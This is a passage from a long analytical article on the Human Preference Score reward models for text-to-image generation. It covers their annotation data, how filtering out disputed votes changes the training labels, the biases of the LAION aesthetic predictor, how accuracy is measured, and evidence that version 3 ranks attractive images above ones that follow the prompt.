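The filter was a model that the researchers trained on 20,000 annotated images. Its design was similar to that of the well-known open model from LAION, the non-profit behind the captioned images mentioned earlier, which they found strongly favoured oil paintings. *HPSv3* explains this only in its supplement, and a reader of the main text would assume that the filter was the LAION model.

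The LAION predictor still indirectly affected which images the annotators had to choose from. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on images filtered with this predictor, and Stable Diffusion made all the images in HPDv1 and many of those in HPDv2.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5 out of 10, a common cut-off for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

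Many objects in those departments are three-dimensional, and a catalogue photograph of a pot may score badly because the photograph is plain. Taylor and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the result. Their second test avoids the problem by using 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. The predictor gave scores of at least 6.5 to 208 of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris street scenes, but to only one of Picasso's 762. It gave low scores to abstract paintings in general, so the preference for oil paintings that *HPSv3* reports is probably a preference for realistic ones.

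The third test covered about 1.2 billion web images that LAION had already filtered at a score of 4.5. Captions mentioning women were more common than expected among images scoring at least 6.5, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Captions are weak evidence of who is in a picture, since people often leave out whatever they consider normal. Taylor and colleagues suggest this is one reason captions mentioning Asian or African people did better than those mentioning Europeans.

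The audit also traced where the predictor's ratings came from. The predictor is a small network that turns CLIP's image vector into a rating from 1 to 10, and LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it alone. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which were images containing logos and text. Schuhmann said in a video that he chose the design by looking at the results and weighted the three sources according to his own taste. This history fits the audit's findings, but it doesn't show which of these decisions caused which bias.

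The replacement for HPDv3 may have some of the same preferences, since it has a similar design, or it may have new ones from its own 20,000 images. The researchers report only that they were trying to correct the preference for oil paintings.

The original predictor also influenced an experiment in the first HPS paper. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with their score, they mixed in 200,231 real images from the LAION subset that the predictor had rated 6.5 or higher, to keep the generator from drifting too far. Those images affected the fine-tuned generator but not the score. The team also trained a comparison model on the real images alone, which helps separate their effect from the score's.

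### What happens to a minority when disputed pairs are dropped

*HPSv3* describes a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset and a stricter one of 95% for training. According to the Hugging Face page for *HPSv3*, the cut-off applies to a confidence score "based on annotators' capabilities", not to the share of annotators who chose the same image. In the page's example, one image receives 12 votes and the other 7, a 63% majority, but the confidence is 0.9999907, which is above both thresholds.

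The page doesn't give the formula, but a standard calculation shows how such a divided vote can lead to near certainty. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time. Each vote for an image then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each vote against it divides them by 4. An image that wins 12–7 has a margin of five votes, so the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1, which is a confidence of 99.9%. If annotators were right 91% of the time, the confidence would be about the published figure.

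The result depends on there being a right answer. If the seven annotators simply like a different kind of picture, the formula counts their votes as mistakes.

To see the effect on training, suppose 70% of people prefer vivid colours, 30% prefer muted ones, and everyone votes accordingly. Researchers prepare 1,000 pairs, each with a vivid and a muted version of the same scene, and nine randomly chosen people vote on each pair. The table compares four ways of turning their votes into training data. The last column gives the score gap between the vivid and muted versions that best fits each result under the Bradley–Terry formula.

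| Rule | Pairs kept | Vivid image preferred | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one person's vote on each pair | 1,000 | 70% | 0.8 |
| Use the majority verdict on every pair | 1,000 | 90% | 2.2 |
| Use the majority verdict if the vote is 6–3 or clearer | 755 | 97% | 3.4 |
| Require 90% of the votes, which means all nine | 40 | 99.95% | 7.6 |

HPDv2's training set uses the first rule, which preserves the minority's share. Majority voting cuts that share from 30% to 10%, because a random group of nine usually contains more people from the majority. The third rule, dropping close votes, cuts it to about 3%, because the muted image rarely wins by a wide margin. A 95% confidence threshold is equivalent to the third rule if annotators are right 80% of the time, because a 6–3 vote then gives 98.5% confidence and a 5–4 vote only 80%.

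The vivid image is ahead under all four rules, so filtering doesn't change which image a program would pick, but it does change the model's estimate of how many people agree. After training on the filtered votes, the model would predict that 97 people in 100 want vivid colours, although 30 in 100 don't. If the population were evenly divided, filtering would remove about half the pairs, but the rest would still be balanced between vivid and muted.

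The same numbers also provide a good argument for filtering. Suppose everyone prefers the vivid image, but hurried annotators click on the wrong one 30% of the time. The third rule then raises the share of correct labels from 70% to 97%. Researchers call such mistakes label noise, and the one-second answers in the sample records suggest that HPDv3 has some. Wrong labels make a model less certain about things people agree on, such as whether a hand should have five fingers.

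To tell noise from differences in taste, researchers would need to know whether the same people keep dissenting in the same way, or whether a person gives the same answer when shown a pair twice. HPDv2 and the published records of HPDv3 do not identify the annotators. HPDv1 links each user's choices, but users judged only their own images, so their choices can't be compared on the same pairs.

According to Taylor and colleagues, the researchers who assembled the contest ratings found that the photographs voters disagreed on most tended to be unconventional, for instance in their technique. If the same is true of generated images, a filter that drops disputed pairs removes experimental pictures more often than ordinary ones. A model trained on few experimental pictures would have little basis for scoring them well.

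The version 3 researchers don't report how changing only the threshold affects the model, so the benefit of the filter is unmeasured. Others could test it, because the released file is supposed to contain all the annotated pairs outside the test set, with vote counts for the new ones, and the 95% cut-off is a setting in the training code.

### Most of version 3's training data came from elsewhere

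The screened panel and the confidence threshold account for less than half of what version 3 learned from. The supplement lists five sources for the 1.52 million training pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New HPDv3 annotations | 652,000 | 43% | The screened panel |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | 23% | Web app users judging images from their own prompts |
| HPDv2 | 250,000 | 16% | The 57 contractors |
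| Midjourney | 150,000 | 10% | Midjourney users on Discord |
| ImageReward | 120,000 | 8% | Recruited and trained annotators |

A third of the pairs, those from Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney, record people choosing among images they had requested themselves, as in HPDv1. No panel voted on these choices, so the data includes minority tastes in proportion to how common they were among the users. The combined preferences are probably more varied than the panel's alone, although all five groups are either recruited annotators or people who were already making AI images. The Midjourney users were comparing pictures from a single generator with a recognisable style.

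The researchers filtered the HPDv2 pairs differently. They assembled a small "golden" set of high-quality examples by hand and used it to train a model with the same design as version 3. They used that model to select pairs from HPDv2, then took a random sample of 250,000. They don't explain the selection rule, but presumably the model kept pairs where it agreed with the contractor. If so, the taste of whoever compiled the golden set determined which of the contractors' choices were kept. The researchers also duplicated some of the golden examples during training to give them more weight.

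These choices also carry over into later models. *HPSv3*++, a model from June 2026, starts from version 3 and learns from a new dataset that covers more capable generators. To preserve version 3's preferences, its developers use orthogonal gradient descent, which restricts each training update to directions that have little effect on what the model learned before.

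## How well the score predicts human choices

Preference accuracy is how often the image a person picked has the higher score. With two images, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy doesn't account for how far apart the scores are, so it can't be used to tell whether a model is overconfident, as version 2.1 may be. It also depends on which images people compared and whose choice counts as correct, and both changed between versions of HPS.

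### How a model can beat a person

Wu and colleagues tested version 1 on 5,000 choices by Discord users, usually among four images. It picked the user's favourite 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for human participants, 32.9% for CLIP and 26.1% for random guessing. The lead over the participants is small enough to be due to chance, but even matching them seems surprising for a model that learned about taste only from people's choices.

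This is because a participant's answer counted as correct only if it matched a stranger's choice, and one person's taste is a poor predictor of another's. Suppose 40% of people would pick the first of four images, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Someone who answers according to their own taste will match another person 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. A model that always picks the most popular image will match 40% of the time, so it can score higher than a person without being a better judge of images.

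In a second test, on 398 pairs with one image from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion, version 1 agreed with the participants 61.5% of the time, and CLIP agreed with them 56.8% of the time. The participants agreed with one another 63.5% of the time.

### Right 70% of the time, and always wrong for the same people

In the previous section's example, 70% of people prefer vivid pictures and 30% prefer muted ones. A score that always favours the vivid picture matches a person's choice 70% of the time. Two people picked at random agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, 12 points less often. But the score is wrong every time for the people who prefer muted pictures.

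Making the score less one-sided would lower its accuracy. If it matches the larger group on a share x of the pairs, it matches the smaller group on the remaining 1 − x, so its overall accuracy is

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

Accuracy is highest when x is 1, so a researcher who keeps the most accurate model will keep the one that always fails the smaller group. To serve both groups, the model would need some information about who is looking at the picture.

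The dissenting 30% of choices may be only mistaken clicks, or they may come from groups of people whose preferences the score predicts poorly. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would help distinguish these cases, but the papers on HPS don't report it.

If many people vote on each pair and the majority's choice counts as correct, the smaller group's preferences may also have no effect on measured accuracy. The score that always favours vivid pictures is then 100% accurate, provided the majority prefers the more vivid picture in every pair.

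### Version 2 and its own test set

Ten people ranked every group of images in the HPDv2 test set. Wu and colleagues report that version 2 of the score was 83.3% accurate, that two people agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, and that one person agreed with the average ranking 85.0% of the time. They conclude that the model can exceed a single person's accuracy.

That conclusion depends on what counted as the correct answer, and their breakdown by generator suggests it was the average ranking. Where there are 400 pairs, every accuracy is a multiple of a quarter of a percentage point, allowing for rounding. Where there are 100, every accuracy is a whole number. This is what you would expect if each pair had one correct answer instead of ten separate votes. The fair comparison is then with 85.0%, which means version 2 did slightly worse than a typical annotator. (The 85.0% may itself be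 a little high, if the average included the person's own ranking.)

The test also contains many easy pairs. Version 2 was right on 98.8% of the pairs comparing GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on only 73.8% of those comparing DALL·E 2 with Stable Diffusion 2.0. CogView2, DALL·E 2, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 supplied images for both training and testing. On pairs from these four generators alone, its average accuracy was 74.6%, nearly nine points lower than on the full test, which also includes real photographs and five other, mostly weaker generators.

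Version 2 did especially poorly on pairs that included an image from VQGAN+CLIP, one of those five. Its accuracy was 51.5%, about chance, when the other image came from FuseDream or VQ-Diffusion. It was 70.5% when the other image came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, although two people agreed on those pairs 81.9% of the time. VQGAN+CLIP makes a picture by adjusting it until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt, which may also raise its score from version 2, a model derived from CLIP. That can't be the whole explanation, because FuseDream works in a similar way and version 2 was accurate when comparing its images with Stable Diffusion's.

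On ImageReward's test set, where every image comes from Stable Diffusion, version 2's accuracy falls to 65.7%. Much of the drop probably comes from harder comparisons, since two people agreed on only 65.3% of them. The same table gives 53.9% for agreement between one person and the average, which is hard to explain because, on any pair, people agree with the majority at least as often as with one another.

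Version 2's published accuracy of 83.3% is likely to be too high, because the researchers chose training settings, such as the learning rate, using the same HPDv2 test set that gives this figure. They searched for the settings with the highest test accuracy using Bayesian optimisation, which automatically picks the next settings to try based on the results of earlier training runs. If you train many models and keep the one with the best test result, you partly select for luck.

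The excess is probably small. Wu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.0000075, and accuracy stayed between 82.9% and 83.3%. Changing the number of retrained text layers from 6 to 22 made a similarly small difference. Tuning might therefore account for a few tenths of a point, but not for version 2's 3.5-point lead over PickScore on this test. A more important advantage is that version 2, unlike PickScore, was trained on choices by the same contractors.

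### Version 3 and home advantage

*HPSv3* gives the accuracy of several scores on four test sets, in percent:

| Score | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS version 3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| HPS version 2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPS version 1 | 63.8 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
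| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Version 3 has the best result in every column here, although another score, MPS, reached 67.5% on ImageReward's test set. But version 3 trained on samples from all four collections, so none of these results shows how well it does on a collection it wasn't trained on. Training the same model on one older dataset at a time gives an idea of how much this matters. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the model reached 70.6% after training on Pick-a-Pic and 64.4% after training on either HPDv2 or ImageReward. On HPDv3's test set, the three models trained on older data scored between 63.4% and 66.6%, at least ten points below version 3.

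The paper puts version 3's gain over version 2 on HPDv3 at 19.3%, but its own table shows a rise from 65.3% to 76.9%, which is 11.6 percentage points, or 17.8% in relative terms. The 19.3% is probably a mistake, since the stated 17.2% gain over PickScore does match the table as a relative increase.

There is no human benchmark for the 76.9%. The 76.5% agreement among HPDv3's annotators can't serve as one because the paper doesn't give the formula for it. The same measure gives 59.9% for HPDv2, where Wu and colleagues found 78.1% agreement between two people, so the two papers must calculate agreement differently.

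### Ranking generators is easier than judging a picture

The version 3 researchers also compared automatic rankings of eleven generators with a human ranking. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Version 3 reached 0.94, version 2 0.87 and CLIP 0.30. They also used Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of generators are in the wrong order. Version 3 scored 0.82, which corresponds to about five misordered pairs out of 55, and version 2 scored 0.76, which corresponds to six or seven. Version 3 therefore misordered one or two fewer pairs than version 2.

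Version 2 ranked generators well even though it was right on only 65.3% of HPDv3 pairs. This is possible because random errors cancel out over many prompts. Suppose people prefer generator A's picture to generator B's on 60% of prompts, and a score is right 65% of the time whichever picture is better. A will then score higher on 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of prompts, which is close to a coin toss for any single prompt. Over the benchmark's 12,000 prompts, however, A would win on about 720 more prompts than B, and chance would almost never reverse a lead that large.

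Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove a consistent bias, so if a score favours glossy portraits, a generator that makes them will still rank too high. The eleven generators also differed greatly in quality, from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to Flux-dev, which makes most of the order easy to get right. A correlation of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that version 3 can sort strong generators from weak ones, but it doesn't show that the score can choose between two good pictures, which is necessary for picking the best of several images or optimising one.

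### Tests on newer images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2*, or MMRB2, is a benchmark with 1,000 text-to-image comparisons that include output from recent generators. Its developers kept pairs on which human experts strongly agreed, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain many of a model's errors. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, ran several scores on it and on an older benchmark, GenAI-Bench. They also had three experts relabel the older benchmark and made a verified version from the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. The results are in percent:

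| Judge | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS version 2 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 55.0 |
| PickScore | 70.0 | 79.2 | 57.6 |
| HPS version 3 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 84.8 | 74.4 |

Dropping disputed or wrongly labelled pairs from the test set raised version 3's accuracy by ten points with no change to the model. Comparing accuracies from different test sets can therefore mislead readers unless they know how the pairs were chosen.

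Version 3 beats GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model prompted to compare the two images, by 6.7 points on GenAI-Bench but trails it by 7.3 points on MMRB2. Version 2 is only five points above chance on MMRB2. These results come from Kan and colleagues, who built a rival model, but a separate test in *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) had almost the same result. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports 59.4% for version 3 on MMRB2, ranging from 54.0% to 68.9% depending on where the prompts came from. It also reports lower figures than the version 3 paper on familiar data: 67.3% on Pick-a-Pic's test set and 74.0% on HPDv3's.

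*HPSv3++* tested version 3 on pairs in which both images came from Qwen-Image, a 2025 generator that was absent from HPDv3's training set. Version 3 matched the human label on 74.8% of pairs judged for aesthetic quality and 73.3% of pairs judged for prompt fidelity. These figures overstate version 3's accuracy because of how the labels were cleaned. The paper dropped a pair when both version 3 and another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, disagreed with the human annotator, so every dropped pair would have counted as an error for version 3.

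About 117,000 of the 164,000 pairs compared on aesthetic quality were kept, along with 95,000 of the 145,000 compared on prompt fidelity. If the test pairs are typical of the whole set, putting the dropped pairs back would reduce version 3's accuracy to about 53% on aesthetic quality and 48% on prompt fidelity. Some of the dropped labels were presumably mistakes, so these estimates are too low. Even so, the published figures are weak evidence that version 3 can choose between two pictures from the same modern generator, as it must when researchers use it as a reward.

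Evidence from outside the usual datasets is scarce. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a test of four reward models, including HPS version 2, on 500 pairs of images from SEA-VL, a Southeast Asian collection with human ratings. The best, VisionReward-Image, matched the ratings on only 46.6% of pairs. But the researchers paired images at random, apparently without a shared prompt, and HPS scores aren't comparable across prompts. The result therefore doesn't establish how well version 2 predicts preferences in that region.

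### Accurate without checking the prompt

The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, yet it is right on 76.8% of HPDv2's test pairs, less than a point behind HPS version 1. A model can therefore score well on that test without checking whether the image matches the prompt. *MJ-Bench*, a benchmark for automatic image judges, tests image quality and prompt fidelity separately. *HPSv3++* reports that version 3 is right on 97.6% of MJ-Bench's quality pairs but only 69.0% of its prompt-fidelity pairs.

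In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept beauty from affecting the comparison by scoring one image against two captions, only one of them correct. When the captions differed in where objects were, version 2 scored the correct one higher 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing. Version 3 did so 85.9% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with no preference training, did so 97.0% of the time. But version 3 was better at predicting the human choices in ImageReward, with 66.8% accuracy against 56.6% for the Qwen model. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens a model's ability to understand pictures.

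Their comparison has two weaknesses. They treat Qwen2.5-VL as version 3's base model, but the version 3 paper names the older Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may be a difference between the two Qwen models. The test also compares scores across prompts, although HPS training doesn't calibrate scores between prompts. In a more controlled experiment in the same paper, which avoids the first problem, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's human choices and tested it at several points during training. It became better at predicting preferences, but its visual understanding stayed well below the original model's, even when they retrained only the last four layers.

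## When beauty counts for more than the request

A preference score combines technical quality, prompt fidelity and taste in one number. Technical quality is how well made the picture is, for example whether it is sharp and the hands have five fingers. Prompt fidelity is how closely the picture shows what the user asked for. Taste covers preferences that aren't right or wrong, such as a liking for vivid or muted colours. The same feature can fall under any of the three. Blur is a technical fault in a passport photo, a matter of taste in a picture of a dancer, and a matter of prompt fidelity if the user asked for it.

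The score doesn't show how much an image's looks and its match to the prompt each contributed. Suppose a generator makes two pictures for "a cat with two horns on its head", a beautiful cat without horns and a blurry cat with them. A model that gives 3 points for looks and 2 for matching the prompt predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the hornless cat. If it gave 2 points for looks and 3 for matching the prompt, it would predict 27. Which prediction is right depends on whose choices the model is meant to predict and what those people thought they were judging.

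Researchers can collect separate judgements of prompt fidelity and aesthetic quality, as *HPSv3++* did. But its aesthetic category still mixed technical quality with taste, because it included plausible anatomy and clear faces as well as composition and colour.

### Instructions that put looks first

The horned cat example comes from the written guidance that Wu and colleagues gave the contractors who ranked images for HPDv2. They asked the contractors to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and gave two rules for difficult cases. If one image is more attractive and better made, or the other is badly distorted or blurred, the better-looking image ranks higher even if the other fits the prompt better. Fit to the prompt decides the order only when the images are about equally appealing.

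In the cat example, one picture has elf ears where the horns should be, but it ranks first because the other has structural faults, repeated elements and blur. For "A pair of skis standing up against a gate", one image is too blurry to show the outline of the skis, so the guidance ranks the clear image first. (The text mistakenly attributes both the blur and the excellent quality to the same picture, but the intended order is obvious.) The example for the second rule is a prompt for a mouse mechanic in blue overalls. Both images look good, so the one that fits the description better ranks first.

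Many people would accept the examples, because they would reject a badly garbled picture whatever it showed. The rule is harder to accept because it also applies when one picture is merely plainer than the other. A contractor who followed it literally would rank a pretty picture that didn't match the prompt above a plainer one that did. HPDv2 records only the rankings, so nobody can tell how often this happened.

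Rewriting the prompts probably made the problem worse. Wu and colleagues told ChatGPT to remove modifiers unrelated to the main content, such as those describing resolution, sharpness, light and image quality. If a user had asked for a dim, blurry picture, ChatGPT would probably have removed those words before any generator made an image. In one published example, the original prompt asks for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis, but the rewritten prompt doesn't mention oil paint. HPDv2 therefore has few prompts that ask for blur or poor light, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn that they are sometimes correct.

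Version 1 had already moved in this direction without such guidance. Wu and colleagues generated images from photograph captions and plotted version 1's scores against CLIP's. The two scores rose together, but version 1 gave more weight to an image's looks and less to how directly it matched the caption. The researchers compared this to the "alignment tax", the abilities a language model loses when developers train it on human preferences.

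Their evidence is a plot, and they don't measure the size of the change. Still, it fits the Discord users' choices. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, picked the users' favourites 31.4% of the time, close to CLIP's 32.9%. All the candidates came from the same prompt and generator, so probably many of them matched the prompt about equally well and users chose between them by looks.

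### Does extra detail lower the score?

A picture can also contain much more than the prompt mentions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scores built on CLIP and BLIP mark such pictures down, although people like them. Their explanation divides the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v; t), and everything else, such as texture and atmosphere. They then approximate the CLIP score as

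CLIP score ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

Here I(t) is the information in the prompt and I(v) is all the information in the image. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units. A plain image conveys 8 of them and adds 12 others, so its total is 20 and its score is 8/√200, or 0.57. A richer image conveys all 10 and adds 30 others, so its total is 40 and its score is 10/√400, or 0.50. The richer image fits the prompt better but scores lower because the extra detail increases the denominator.

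This is more of an analogy than a derivation, because a cosine doesn't measure the amount of information. Ba and colleagues also say that CLIP's training leads the encoder to keep only what helps it match images to captions. If the encoder discarded the extra detail altogether, that detail couldn't lower the score. A weaker form of the idea is still plausible, since unrequested objects and scenery may pull the image's vector away from a short prompt's vector.

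To test it, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had a language model expand them, and generated new images from the longer versions. Each prompt had three images: the one a user had rejected, the one the user had preferred, and the new one, which the researchers treated as the best. CLIP scored the new image above the user's preferred one only 52.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for ImageReward, 71.6% for HPS version 2 and 75.4% for PickScore.

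The figure for version 2 doesn't support the claim that this version penalises detailed images, because a consistent penalty would have pushed the figure below 50%. However, the new images came from more advanced generators, and their better technical quality may have hidden a penalty for detail. The labels are also doubtful. Ba and colleagues' own model ranked the new image above the user's favourite in 100% of cases. People seldom agree so completely about images, so the model may have learned to recognise which generator made each image.

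In a second comparison, the researchers used the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, to make one set of images from short prompts and another from expanded prompts. With the expanded prompts, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326, or 1.4 points when scores are multiplied by 100. The average HPS version 2 score fell from 0.277 to 0.276, or about 0.1 points on the same scale, which corresponds to a predicted preference split of roughly 52 to 48. The LAION aesthetic predictor's average rose from 6.56 to 6.78. Preference training seems to have removed most of CLIP's penalty for added detail without replacing it with a reward.

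Ba and colleagues didn't test version 3, and their formula doesn't apply to it because version 3 doesn't use a cosine. Extra detail therefore doesn't automatically lower a picture's score. The annotation guidance in *HPSv3* also listed fineness of detail first among the things to consider, which makes a learned preference for detail more likely than a penalty.

Version 3 can still underrate good images for other reasons. *HPSv3++* shows examples in which version 3 scores poor or off-topic pictures above better ones. A rival team chose these examples, but it also measured how widely version 3's scores vary among images for one prompt. The standard deviation was 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from the era of version 3's training data, and 2.79 for the newer Qwen-Image. The team attributes the narrower spread to unfamiliar images, but Qwen-Image's pictures may also be more alike.

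### Asking for an unattractive picture

If a score gives too much weight to beauty, the effect should be clearest when the user doesn't want a beautiful picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, built a test of such requests from 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they drew two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion, and took the descriptions of a "bad" result from another reward model's labelling guide. A large language model then wrote these flaws into the prompt as instructions.

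Ten image generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged which picture fitted the altered prompt better, and the researchers dropped ties. Its judgements agreed well with human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each reward model then scored both pictures against the altered prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better-fitting picture scored higher.

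| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| HPS version 1 | 83.5 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| MPS | 70.6 |
| HPS version 2.1 | 56.5 |
| HPS version 3 | 38.1 |

Version 3 did worse than chance. The task's difficulty can't explain this, since the much smaller CLIP and BLIP models managed it. The paper also gives F1 scores, which don't count correct picks of the ordinary picture. Together with most of the accuracies, these scores imply that the unattractive picture was the right answer in nearly every pair. Version 3's accuracy of 38.1% is therefore close to the share of pairs in which it scored the unattractive picture higher.

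Each version of HPS predicts human choices better than the last but does worse on this test. This may be because version 1 was trained on users' judgments of images they had requested, while annotators for the later versions had instructions that stressed looks. But version 1 also had far less training than the others. It started from CLIP ViT-L/14 and may have stayed close to CLIP's 91.3% because its weights changed less. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model for the same time on each dataset.

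Guo and colleagues also tested image generators, including DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained further with two rewards, HPS version 2.1 and the CLIP score. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture from the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. Another version, PrefFlux, had extra training on following complicated prompts and behaved much more like Flux Dev. The result doesn't extend to every preference reward, since training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore caused no detectable fall in how often it followed the altered prompts.

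### Unhappy faces

Some of the altered prompts asked for negative emotions, and Guo and colleagues tested such emotions separately. They used Google's Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people and then edit them into sad, angry and fearful versions, trying to keep everything else the same. They scored the pictures against prompts that described the negative emotion. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the picture with the requested emotion scored higher.

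| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| HPS version 2 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| ImageReward | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPS version 3 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

(The row for version 2 may refer to version 2.1, which the researchers used in their main test.)

Version 3 usually gave the higher score to a happy face when the prompt asked for an angry one. However, the experiment is flawed because every unhappy picture was an edit of a happy one, and editing can leave slight damage that lowers a score sensitive to technical quality. Editing some of the unhappy faces back into happy ones would show how much this matters. Editing damage seems unlikely to fully explain a result as low as 19%, but it could explain part of the gap.

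The same pattern appeared in generated pictures. The researchers wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for the emotion, filled the blank with each of four emotions, and used BLIP to rate how well the face in each picture showed the named emotion. For happiness, DanceFlux scored 0.61 and the original Flux Dev scored 0.50. For anger, DanceFlux scored 0.27 and Flux Dev scored 0.51. DanceFlux also scored lower than Flux Dev on fear and sadness. DanceFlux's reward included CLIP too, but CLIP should have favoured whatever emotion the prompt named, so HPS is the more likely cause.

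### Blurred photographs and real paintings

Generated pictures of "bad" photography might just be bad pictures, so Guo and colleagues also used work by real photographers. An AI agent searched AVA, a large collection from photography websites, for deliberate effects such as motion blur and film grain. Another model checked the results and wrote two captions for each photograph, with and without the style. This left 2,928 photographs. For each one, the researchers generated a clean picture from the caption without the style, then scored both the photograph and the generated picture against the caption that included the style.

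Version 3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 for the look of degraded film. These gaps are very large, since a difference of one point already means a predicted split of 73 to 27 if the spreads are ignored. But each comparison also compared a photograph with a generated picture. Without the same comparison for ordinary AVA photographs, it isn't clear how much of the 5.9 points comes from the unusual style.

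The evidence on paintings is weaker. Guo and colleagues had a model caption about 10,000 works from LAPIS, an art dataset, and version 3 scored them 5.86 on average. That would rank them tenth of 12 on version 3's benchmark, below most of the image generators. Guo and colleagues place the works just above Hunyuan, but Hunyuan's published average is 8.19, so the works belong just above Stable Diffusion 3. Many works scored below zero, including abstract compositions and clearly painted scenes. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15.

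These comparisons use different prompts for the paintings and the generators, so a low score may come from the caption rather than the painting. The researchers checked that BLIP could match the paintings to their captions, which shows that the captions were accurate but not that version 3 interpreted the paintings correctly and scored them low for their style. A fairer test would generate pictures from the same captions and compare each picture's score with the painting's. Until someone does this, the claim that version 3 penalises abstract art is plausible but unproven.

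### A default that doesn't give way

There is a good case for a score that favours attractive pictures. Someone who types "a cat" presumably wants a nice picture of one, and a score that ignored looks would be of little use to them. Wu and colleagues described both HPDv1 and HPDv2 as datasets for research on "human aesthetic preference". They never intended them for judging deliberately ugly art, and Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their developers claimed.

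The test prompts are also unusual, since few people ask for a street scene with several visual faults at once. The paper has no figures on how often users want anything similar. Almost everyone might see some of the requested faults, especially lack of clarity, as defects. Guo and colleagues reply that most of the 12 qualities are stylistic choices, and that even blur can convey motion or mood.

The argument for a default holds only if users can override it by asking for something else. One of the altered prompts asked for missing background detail, poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality image. Against that prompt, version 3 gave the ordinary picture 11.56 and the picture that followed the instructions 0.17. If the spreads are ignored, that gap implies that only about one person in 88,000 would choose the picture that followed the instructions. The researchers picked this example to make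 their point, but version 3 also favoured the wrong picture in 62% of all the pairs. Mannering and colleagues found a similar pattern with faces, where attractive ones kept their advantage with every caption they used.

It is also harder to defend version 3 than the earlier versions by saying that the score was never meant for such requests, because *HPSv3* presents it as a way to evaluate semantic alignment (prompt fidelity) as well as realism and aesthetic appeal. A user could reasonably expect the word "blurry" in a prompt to help a blurry picture's score. It mostly does in version 1, does so only slightly more often than chance in version 2.1, and usually doesn't in version 3.

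If developers use version 3 as a reward, the generator may lose the ability to make unattractive pictures. Optimisation may also introduce artefacts or oversaturated colours. Guo and colleagues add that people may then adjust their requests to what the generator does well, an effect the researchers call "reversed alignment". Their experiments tested only models, so this remains a prediction about users.

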